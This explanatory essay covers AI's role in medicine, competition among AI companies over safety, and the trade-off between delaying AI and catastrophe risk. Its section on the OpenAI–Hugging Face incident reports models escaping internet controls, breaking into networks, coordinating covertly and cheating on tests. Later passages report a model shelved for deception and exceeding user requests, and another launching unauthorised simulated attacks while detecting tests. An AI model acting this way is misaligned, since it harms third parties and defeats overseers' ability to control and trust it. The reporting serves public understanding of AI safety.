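The total benefits and harms of AI in biology are also a poor guide to individual safeguards. Even if the field does far more good than harm overall, it might be wise to restrict a model that helps few patients and many attackers. An alarming total risk would likewise be no reason to restrict a program that reads X-rays.

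Their alternative works best where a project has little potential for misuse. A new antibiotic would help patients with resistant infections and might also help after a bacterial attack. Public money for NIST would be even more useful, because verifying screening software faster would make DNA orders safer and easier. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

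Other investments would still require the choice that Lu and Lewis hope to look beyond. They cite a proposal for the US Department of Energy to build a "Web of Biological Data", where companies, universities and governments would share data for training AI. More data could produce better medical models, but someone would have to decide whether to include detailed measurements of dangerous viruses. Leaving them out would hinder some vaccine researchers, while including them would weaken the limits on training data.

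Lu and Lewis accept that hard choices will remain, and propose that scientists, technologists and the public deliberate about them together. That could work well for broad questions, such as how much delay researchers should tolerate for security. It would be harder for decisions about a particular virus dataset, because officials could not safely tell the public everything that makes it dangerous.

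## How competition between private companies affects safety and medical priorities

Safeguards take time and money, so an AI company that spends more on them than its rivals may fall behind. Competition can therefore push companies to take bigger risks than they would like. It can also spread good safety practices and bring money into medicine, though not always for the diseases that do the most harm.

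### Why one company may not slow down alone

Suppose five companies are building similar models, and one considers a three-month delay to finish its safety tests.

1. During the delay, some customers go to rivals, which costs the company $2 billion.
2. The tests make a disaster less likely, which is worth $10 billion to the world.
3. Almost all of that benefit goes to other people. Each of the five companies gets $200 million of it, because a disaster would hurt its business too.
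4. The company would lose $2 billion to gain $200 million, so it doesn't delay. The other four reason in the same way.

If all five delayed together, customers would have nowhere else to go. Suppose each company then lost only $500 million. Each would gain $200 million from its own tests and $800 million from the others' tests, so all five would be better off. In a *race to the bottom*, companies fail to reach or enforce an agreement to delay together, and they cut back on safety to keep up with one another.

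### The University of Chicago model

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this problem mathematically in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each company has limited resources and decides how much to put into speed and how much into safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe, which the economists call "doom", but delays AGI. The winner expects a large prize, while doom harms every company, including those that never joined the race.

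The main result is that more companies make the race more dangerous. Each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. This happens even if the industry's total resources stay the same.

When more than a critical number of companies compete, they keep racing to build AGI even though the winner can expect a net loss. As a simplified example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if all goes well, every company loses 600 in the event of doom, and the chance of doom is 20 per cent. The winner can expect 80 − 120 = −40, so every company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a company that stays out while a rival builds it can expect −120. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it can expect 40 − 120 = −80, a smaller loss than if it stays out.

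The expected loss of 120 is the same whether or not the company joins, so it does not affect the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to countries and concludes that they would race no matter how large the catastrophe. In the example, the company would still gain by joining if that raised the chance of catastrophe to 25 per cent, but not to 30 per cent.

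When one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off (UChicago Harris, 2026). The commitment is convincing only if rivals can check it and the company can't easily abandon it. Otherwise, rivals may use the delay to get ahead. Common rules could solve this problem, which may be why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions to compete.

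More resources for each company always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, the extra resources also make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work, but above the critical number of companies they make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. However, limiting competition could concentrate power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue that competition helps prevent this.

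Other economists find that competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that choose when to release an AI product. Releasing first wins customers, but it also reveals to the rival whether the technology is safe. If the first-mover advantage is large, both may release too early. If the technology is riskier, each may wait for the other to release first, even when they would earn more in total if both released. However, the model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that has escaped human control.

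### The race to the top

Amodei helped found Anthropic on the idea that competition can also raise safety standards, which he calls a *race to the top*. Anthropic tries to show that careful practices are possible and to give its rivals reasons to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt. When someone joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

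Recruitment could plausibly push AI companies toward safer practices, because they compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and the pressure only works for practices that recruits know about and value. Amodei also acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators lasting access, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar scheme with four organisations on 16 November. The timing is consistent with a race to the top, in which competition pushes companies to match each other's safety measures. But the White House had also backed such steps by then, and OpenAI had just had a serious accident, so either may have contributed to its decision.

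Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators would achieve much if AI companies admit them voluntarily. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for a fifth of the pay may also soon apply to join them. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest, which should help, but the company could still end the scheme.

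### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. Many were trying to cheat on test problems they could not solve.

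OpenAI had safeguards that would probably have helped, but it used them mainly for its customers' models. It later found that the instructions and software it normally uses with ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during these tests. Its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. One team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how serious this activity was.

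*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition encourages companies to invest in safety that also improves the product, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. The gap between customer and internal safeguards fits this argument, since customers notice when a released model misbehaves but don't see internal tests. Still, OpenAI's account does not show that haste caused the incident. The company reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do, and teams in any organisation can fail to pass on a warning.

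Hugging Face suffered some of the harm from a test it had no part in. The test also set OpenAI back. The company paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, at what it called "significant cost". So a warning can slow a company down without a law, contrary to the most pessimistic versions of the race argument. But OpenAI also had a selfish reason to pause, since the agents had broken into its own network.

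The industry put some pressure on OpenAI to be open. In July, other AI executives demanded more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it on 26 August, the same day as an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Other companies could learn from both, and had reason to, because Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

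### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and tended to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

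OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra while competing with other companies to release new models. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

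Commercial interest may also have favoured not releasing the model, because a model that deceives its users and ignores the limits of a task is a bad product. Still, a company that cared only about staying ahead might have released it. The delay was fairly short. OpenAI kept the same base model for future versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A harder test would be a model that customers liked but that made a catastrophe more likely.

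GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, comes closer to that test. Jackson points out that on the day OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Jackson credits OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 but thinks a government should make such decisions. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division were behind and had strong reasons to release their next models quickly, whatever OpenAI did.

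### The November statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signers a "rare coalition".

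Some signers want AI to advance much faster, while others want to stop it, so they probably had different objections to Anthropic. Their fame is little evidence of how safe its models are. The statement's specific charge that Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges is more useful. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers cited its decision in February 2026 to drop unilateral commitments to pause. This fits the race argument, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole commercial loss. The decision also makes Anthropic's later promises less convincing to rivals, who may expect it to drop those too.

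In his defence, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which is already ahead.

Amodei and the signers seem to agree that a reputation for safety is valuable. Amodei thinks this encourages other companies to behave better, while the signers think Anthropic exploits its reputation to gain money and power. Both could be right, since a company can improve its rivals' practices and still take unacceptable risks itself.

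### Whether private money brings medicines sooner

Competition also affects which medicines reach patients. The case for private funding is that investors can decide quickly, accept many failures and pay for large trials in the hope of a large profit. Public funding can be slow. Fist, Burga and Hwang say in *Preparing for Launch* that scientists who lead publicly funded projects spend almost half their time on grant paperwork.

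Private companies rely heavily on public research. Ekaterina Galkina Cleary and colleagues found in 2023 that research funded by the National Institutes of Health contributed to 354 of the 356 drugs approved in the United States from 2010 to 2019. Most of this public funding paid for basic science, such as the study of drug targets, while companies paid for most of the later development. Losing either source of money would probably delay many medicines.

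Public money can also make companies faster. Fist and colleagues credit Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID vaccines, with much of the reason the first mRNA vaccine arrived so quickly. The programme combined financial incentives for companies with quicker regulation. The government removed much of the financial risk for the companies, which did much of the work.

### Diseases and treatments that offer little profit

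A company needs revenue to pay for research, and patients who have no money can't provide it. Suppose one disease affects 100,000 people whose insurers would each pay $20,000 a year for a drug, and another affects 10 million people whose health systems could pay $20 a year for each patient. The first market is worth $2 billion a year and the second $200 million, although the second disease has 100 times as many patients.

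Fexinidazole, the first all-pill treatment for sleeping sickness, came from a partnership between the drug company Sanofi and a nonprofit, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative. Sleeping sickness is a deadly infection that mostly affects poor people in rural Africa, and governments and charities pay for most research on such diseases. Antibiotics have a different problem. Doctors try to save new ones for infections that resist older drugs, which is good for public health but keeps sales low.

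Companies also have little reason to study treatments they can't patent. Fist and colleagues include such studies among the work that markets may neglect, along with basic neuroscience and repeating earlier studies to check their results. During the COVID pandemic, the publicly funded RECOVERY trial in Britain showed that dexamethasone, a cheap old steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. A company that had paid for the trial would have earned little, because many manufacturers already sold the drug.

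AI could make this mismatch more obvious. It can search cheaply for new uses of old drugs, but someone still has to pay for a trial of each promising one. A company may be able to patent a new use for an off-patent drug, but doctors can often prescribe another manufacturer's cheaper version.

By making discovery cheaper, AI could make drugs for some neglected diseases profitable. Suppose a drug would earn $200 million, and its developer would have to spend $100 million on discovery and $150 million on trials. The company would lose $50 million. If AI cut the cost of discovery to $20 million, the company would make a profit of $30 million. But if the drug would earn only $100 million, even free discovery would not make it profitable, because the trials alone would cost more than the drug would earn. For such diseases, public money for trials would help more than better AI.

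### What AI companies spend on biomedicine

None of the leading AI companies seems to publish how much it spends on biomedicine compared with general capabilities, and the available figures are hard to compare. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, raised $600 million in 2025. Alphabet's capital spending that year, mostly on servers and data centres, was about $91 billion, roughly 150 times as much. But the data centres also serve Google's search engine and cloud customers, and Isomorphic did not spend all the money in one year.

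In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion for health and for protection against the risks of AI. It did not say how it would divide the money between the two or how quickly it would spend it.

A general model that gets better at planning experiments may help biologists even if its developer never counted the work as biomedical, so a small biomedical budget doesn't prove that a company neglects medicine. For the same reason, outsiders can't use budgets to check a company's claim that it is building AI to cure disease. Such claims would be easier to check if companies published how much computing power they use for biomedical research and which clinical trials they pay for.

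### Promises of cures to investors

Amodei predicted cures within a decade in a video for prospective shareholders, so his forecast deserves more scrutiny than it would from someone with nothing to sell. Investors who believe it may pay more for Anthropic's shares, and they have to decide whether to buy years before anyone can tell whether it was right. Karpf reports that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion, far more than drug sales alone could provide. The company could therefore make its shareholders rich by selling software for other kinds of work, even if it never helped to cure a disease. Investors who expect this have little reason to check the medical forecast carefully.

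US law protects many company forecasts from lawsuits if they come with suitable warnings, but this protection does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore has some legal reason to be careful about its forecasts, but a court might treat a vague promise about ending disease as ordinary sales talk.

A financial interest does not make the prediction false. Amodei began as a biologist and made similar forecasts in 2024, long before the share sale, so he probably believes them. People can be sincere and still mistaken, especially when they would profit from being right. Clinical results are a better test than motives. If Anthropic's drug candidates start to pass Phase II much more often than other companies' do, the forecast will deserve more confidence.

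## Whether medical progress needs the most powerful general AI

Amodei's forecast of rapid cures depends on general models becoming much more capable than they are today. Some critics of the AI companies think specialised tools could provide most of what medicine needs. If they are right, governments could restrict the riskiest general systems without making patients wait much longer for cures.

### The case for specialised tools

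The best-known expression of this view is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by more than 71,000 people. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than any human at almost every mental task. The signers call for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports it. They write in the preamble that new AI tools may bring great gains in health, and they do not oppose AI in medicine.

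Some signers think nobody needs superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who wants tools that help cure diseases but calls superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is more careful, saying that advances in frontier AI could help solve major global problems and discussing how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The signers agree on a ban for now but may disagree about whether medicine will ever need superintelligence.

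Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, argued in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A specialized program may predict toxicity better than any chemist, but it cannot make its own plans or break into a computer network. Relying on such tools would therefore reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but would do much less to prevent biological misuse, since a narrow program like MegaSyn can still design poisons.

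Javorsky, who also works at the institute, wants people to ask whether a lack of intelligence is holding up progress on each medical problem and, if so, whether current AI could help. She would put more money into tools that predict toxicity, find new uses for old drugs and detect cancer in blood samples. She compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that private investors were expected to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. However, much of the investment in AI pays for data centres that also serve ordinary customers, and investors who could not fund superintelligence would not necessarily fund cancer research instead. A government would probably have to help pay for specialised tools if it wanted them to replace general ones.

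Two of Javorsky's supporting claims are weak, though her main argument doesn't depend on either. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), a podcast episode in which she appeared, carries a note that her 73-day doubling time for medical knowledge comes from a 2011 paper that gives no method for it. The note also corrects her statement that medicine has never cured a complex chronic disease, since doctors can cure hepatitis C and some leukaemias.

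In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, Thayer (2026) proposed in November that AI development should shift from self-improvement to curing cancer, with safety and public benefit in mind. This differs from a ban on superintelligence, because a company could use its frontier models for cancer research and still make them more powerful. But it would be hard to separate cancer research from self-improvement, because a model that gets better at planning cancer experiments and writing code to analyse them will probably get better at AI research too.

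### Why limits on general models could slow medicine

Scientists are starting to use general models to help them work with specialised ones. Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss company that tests proteins for customers, expects general models to plan projects and coordinate the specialised tools. Without a general model, a person has to install the software, choose the settings and pass results from one program to the next. Anthropic says Claude Science, its product for researchers, can connect to the tools and private data a laboratory already uses.

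General models can also take over routine analysis. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 received raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check what they have made and how pure it is. It returned results in 23 and 19 minutes and estimated purity at 96.4 per cent, against the laboratory's 96.33. The laboratory's report took four days, but most of that was probably waiting, because its records show about two minutes of hands-on processing per spectrum for one of the instruments.

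A ban on superintelligence, like pacing, would let scientists keep the models they already have. It would slow medical progress only by keeping them from getting better ones.

### Anthropic's protein-design experiment

The protein experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives the most detailed evidence of what a general model can add. The aim was to design binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. According to Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Anthropic's staff chose 16 targets and wrote about 16,000 words of instructions, which explained how to run such a project but did not specify where on any target to bind. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, then worked for 24 to 48 hours at a time:

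1. Claude read about each target and chose a patch of its surface to bind, usually one where a natural partner attaches.
2. It installed and ran publicly available specialised models. Some, such as RFdiffusion, generated shapes for a protein that might fit the patch. Others, mainly a version of ProteinMPNN, chose amino acids that should fold into each shape.
3. Further specialised models, including ESMFold2, predicted how well each design and its target would fit together. Claude used their scores to discard weak designs, improve promising ones and rank the best 30 for each target.
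4. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins exactly as Claude had designed them. They fixed each design to a surface, washed the target over it at several concentrations and measured how much stuck. Neither company knew which Claude model had produced a design or how highly Claude had ranked it.

One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Across the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27 per cent) bound, and Claude found at least one binder for 14 of them. For TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, 72 of 90 designs bound, but none of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein did. The computer scores had done little to predict that failure.

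Anthropic puts the usual success rate at 10 to 15 per cent, based on a public database of other groups' designs, which had different targets and budgets. A closer comparison is an open competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1, whose entries Adaptyv Bio had also measured. In that competition, 9 of 245 entries bound, compared with 28 of Claude's 90 designs, but Claude's reading list included a report on the competition. The experiment shows that a general model can do work that usually takes a specialist days or weeks. It doesn't show that Claude is better than human experts, because none attempted the same task with the same tools and budget.

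Much of the skill in judging which designs would bind came from the specialised models. Shanehsazzadeh found that Claude's ranking, based largely on those models' scores, picked out binders about as well as the scores did, but no better. Specialised models had also brought an earlier and much larger improvement. Early projects screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent methods need only tens to hundreds. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, released ESMFold2 in May. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target binders* (2026) reports that this model had already produced laboratory-confirmed binders for five targets in cancer and immunology.

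None of Claude's 354 binders is a medicine, and Anthropic calls binding "just the first step". Nobody tested whether the binders change what their targets do, or checked their predicted shapes by experiment. Before a clinical trial, researchers would have to show that a binder has a useful effect in cells, does not affect other proteins, lasts long enough in the body and does not cause a dangerous immune reaction. They would also need to test it in animals. The results are more encouraging here, because 130 of the 233 binders that Twist tested on the mouse version of their target also bound to it. However, small binders are not a standard type of drug.

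Suppose a specialist needs four weeks to design binders for a target and Claude needs two days. Claude would save less than a month of a programme that takes 12 years. The benefit could be much greater for a laboratory with a promising target but no specialist, because the work might otherwise never happen. The experiment's budget for running the specialised models on a single target was $10,000.

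### How AlphaFold differs

AlphaFold made a large contribution to biology without relying on a general model. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for almost every human protein. Transformer reports that scientists had taken about 50 years to do half of that work by hand. Protein folding suited AI unusually well, partly because DeepMind could train AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a huge public collection of measured structures in a standard format.

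Cancer researchers have no equivalent collection, and a cancer treatment could be anything from a simple molecule to a living cell. Transformer argues that AI does best on problems about single molecules, and that these problems are the furthest from the diseases people most want to cure. Even knowing the exact structure of every protein would not explain why tumours spread.

A ban on superintelligence would not have delayed AlphaFold. But people had to define the problem for AlphaFold, and biologists still decide how to use its predictions. Claude did this kind of work with the specialised models in Anthropic's experiment. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a specialised system can solve a well-defined problem, but weaker evidence that such systems could replace general models where scientists don't yet know how to define the problem.

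Specialised models also benefit from general AI research. ESMFold2, for example, is a protein language model, which treats a protein's sequence of amino acids rather like a sentence and uses methods that researchers first developed for text. A slowdown in general AI research could therefore affect medicine even if biologists used only specialised models, though published methods would remain available.

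### Whether existing models are enough

Scientists could make a lot of progress with the AI they already have. Javorsky's roadmap, *AI vs Cancer*, describes "huge untapped potential" in today's systems. She gives the example of halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and validated in 2020. Patients still cannot get it, which she blames on low profits from antibiotics. That may not be the whole explanation, since six years is not long for a new drug, but a more intelligent model would not have made antibiotics more profitable.

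Existing models are probably not enough for cures on the scale Amodei predicts. His forecast is about systems that could do a biologist's whole job, while GPT-6 Astra still rarely chose the right next experiment in the LabBench tests. In *F Cancer*, Marcus agrees with much of Javorsky's essay but thinks beating cancer will also take deeper forms of AI. If he is right, larger versions of today's general models might not be enough either.

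### What better general models would add

Anthropic's experiment tested two general models on the same 13 targets. Opus 4.8 produced 88 binders from 390 designs and Mythos Preview produced 104, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, with 2.8 times as much computing power for each, it produced 143. More time and computing power therefore seem to have helped more than a change of model. Opus 4.8 also produced all 12 of the binders for TNFα, an inflammation protein that several expert groups had failed to bind, although Anthropic considers Mythos Preview the more capable model overall.

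This evidence is weak because Anthropic ran almost every combination of model and target only once. Binder design also leaves little room for a better general model to improve results, because specialised models do so much of the evaluation. A better general model might add more to work without a standard procedure, such as deciding which protein drives a disease.

Transformer accepts that superhuman AI could help researchers choose experiments and analyse their data, but argues that it could not learn how a disease progresses if nobody has fully recorded this in a living body. The AI would also need a physical way to carry out experiments. Jacob Kimmel, whose company studies ageing, says that industrial robots still struggle with laboratory work because it involves many small decisions based on faint signals.

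A reply to the forum post *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* is much more optimistic. It suggests that superintelligence could learn from trillions of miniature experiments on chips, or simulate biology from first principles and so replace human trials that would take decades. Javorsky counters that simulating one person for a week would take as long as the universe has existed, even with processors covering the Earth.

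Her objection applies to simulating nearly everything in the body, but a useful simulation could leave out most of the detail. Weather forecasters can do without tracking every molecule of air because they have equations for the atmosphere, but biologists have nothing comparable for the body. Even a superintelligence would need measurements from living people to find out which details matter. Experiments on chips would help only to the extent that the chips behave like patients, and Javorsky says that 97 per cent of cures in mice fail in humans.

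Better general models would help most if scientists have overlooked answers in their existing data or have been running the wrong experiments, and least where the necessary measurements don't exist and would take years to collect.

### Whether medicine needs recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses a recent report by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic had made two years' worth of progress in one year, as measured by test scores, and that AI help with writing code caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR was very uncertain about this. Anthropic had commissioned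 the report and removed the most useful evidence from the public version.

A biologist can use a model in the same way whether people or other models built it, so AI self-improvement matters to medicine mainly because it could bring better models sooner. Suppose people would need four years to build a model that could work out what causes Alzheimer's disease. If AI doubled the pace, the model would arrive two years earlier, and a treatment might too. Even an instant intelligence explosion would save only four years, unless people could never build such a model by themselves.

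Self-improvement would save less time if the model could not be used until something else was ready. If it needed patient records that would take five years to collect, a model that arrived in four years would be early enough, and self-improvement would not make the treatment available any sooner. Governments could therefore reduce the medical harm from slower AI by using the time to collect data that future models will need.

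### Differential technology development

Differential technology development means advancing protective and beneficial technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002, and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it in a 2022 paper. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. For example, a program that designs new flu viruses would do less harm if a vaccine against every kind of flu already existed.

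Sandbrink and colleagues write that one technology can reduce the risk from another by making it safer, defending people against it, or offering similar benefits with less danger. The Future of Life Institute hopes that specialised medical AI can do the last of these by providing cures without superintelligence.

The approach works best when the technologies are separate. A government can pay for air filters and DNA screening while refusing to fund experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But in a general model, the same training can produce both useful and dangerous abilities. About two-thirds of the instructions in Anthropic's protein experiment covered how to run a long project: delegating work to other agents, keeping to a budget and checking results. An agent could use the same skills to carry out a long cyberattack.

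After training, developers can try to separate the uses by controlling access. In August 2026 Anthropic was withholding protein design from general users of Claude Fable 5 while it prepared an access programme for scientists. This may reduce biological misuse, but it is almost the reverse of what Thayer wants, because it restricts the model's use in biology but not in AI research. To direct AI at cancer, a company would have to give cancer researchers access and limit how much its own engineers use AI to build the next model.

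A government could fund specialised models and medical data while limiting the largest training runs for general models. It would then not have to separate a single model's helpful abilities from its harmful ones. Some specialised models, such as those that predict how a virus could escape immunity, would still need safeguards.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Anthropic released its instructions and results, so other laboratories could run a fairer comparison. They could give human specialists, an older general model and a newer one the same targets, specialised tools and budget, then repeat the test with better specialised tools. If the newer model improved results more than the better tools did, limits on general models would be more likely to slow medicine, while the opposite result would strengthen the case for relying on specialised tools. The laboratories should also test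 the designs in cells and animals, since an advantage in binding might disappear there.

It would be even more useful to know whether better general models can predict which drugs will work in patients. Researchers could ask older and newer models to forecast the results of Phase II trials that are about to finish, and compare their forecasts with those of specialised models and human experts. The models could not have read the results in advance, and the answers would arrive much sooner than for drugs the models had designed. Good forecasts would suggest that better models could help companies avoid some expensive failures, though they would not prove that the models could invent a cure.

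Drug companies could also publish how long their programmes spend waiting for decisions, laboratory results and patients. Better general models could save a lot of time if scientists' decisions cause much of the delay, but not if programmes mostly wait for cells to grow and patients to enrol.

To assess recursive self-improvement, outside researchers would need to see the evidence that Anthropic withheld from METR's public report. They would also need to check whether the models that improved so quickly at coding had improved as much at biology, because patients would gain little from faster progress that mostly made models better at programming.

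## Comparing deaths from delay with the risk of catastrophe

If more powerful general AI would bring cures sooner, slowing its development would cause more deaths from disease. The delay could still prevent more deaths than it caused by making a catastrophe less likely. A simple calculation shows how much less likely the catastrophe would have to become for that to happen.

### The break-even calculation

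Suppose that *D* people die each year and that mature AI-enabled medicine would prevent a share *q* of those deaths. A government delays general AI by *T* years, and a fraction *f* of the delay reaches patients. This fraction may be well below 1, because trials take as long as before and specialised models keep improving. The cost of delay is then about:

*f* × *q* × *D* × *T* lives

A catastrophe that killed everyone would take *N* lives, where *N* is the world's population. The break-even risk reduction, the fall in the probability of catastrophe at which the delay saves as many lives as it costs, is therefore:

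*f* × *q* × *D* × *T* ÷ *N*

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, roughly as many as cancer, heart disease and strokes cause today. If a one-year delay in AI development held up treatments by a full year, 30 million more people would die. To prevent as many expected deaths, the delay would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.37 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.63 per cent.

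| Delay | Share of deaths AI would prevent | Fraction of delay that reaches patients | Lives lost | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | 1 | 7.5 million | 0.09 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1 | 30 million | 0.37 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6 million | 0.07 |
| 1 year | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 million | 0.015 |
| 5 years | 0.5 | 1 | 150 million | 1.8 |

Whether 0.37 points is a large reduction depends on how large the risk is. If the risk is 10 per cent, an extra year would need to remove only a twenty-seventh of it to justify the delay. If it is 1 per cent, the year would need to remove more than a third. At 0.3 per cent, even removing the whole risk would not justify the delay, unless treatments reached patients less than a full year late.

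The calculation gives every life equal weight, although disease mostly kills old people and a catastrophe would kill children too. If a cure gave the average patient 15 more years and a catastrophe took 40 years from the average person, counting years instead of lives would lower the break-even figure from 0.37 to 0.14 percentage points. If a catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the figure based on lives would rise tenfold, to 3.7 points. The calculation also leaves out future generations and assumes that the cures would otherwise arrive.

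All this concerns the pace of general AI. The cost of safeguards against biological misuse needs a separate estimate.

*The costs of caution*, a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, makes the case against delay in similar terms, even though its author wants AI companies to move much more slowly. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced technology could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. The post argues that if people could have cured cancer by 2200, AI that does the work of human researchers might well do it within years. One commenter expected bottlenecks to prevent a jump of a century. A reply argued that even if trials and manufacturing took years, AI that arrived in 2035 could still bring a cure forward from 2200 to 2040.

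In that example, AI brings the cure forward by 160 years, but delaying AI by one year would postpone the cure only from 2040 to 2041. Never building such AI would therefore do far more harm than delaying it by a year, so an estimate of the first harm is a poor estimate of the second.

### Bostrom's choice between launching and never launching

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed argument that people should accept a high risk. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

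His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

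This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people had 60 years left with superintelligence and 40 without it, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three, or two in three if life also became twice as good.

### How long to wait

Few people who want slower AI propose never building it, so Bostrom's second model is more useful for the dispute over pace. It asks how long to wait while researchers make the launch safer. The model has four quantities:

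- *m*₀ is the yearly risk of dying before the launch, which he sets at 1/40.
- *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers that probability. If it falls by a share *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

After a wait of *t* years, the average person can expect to live this many years from today:

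E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

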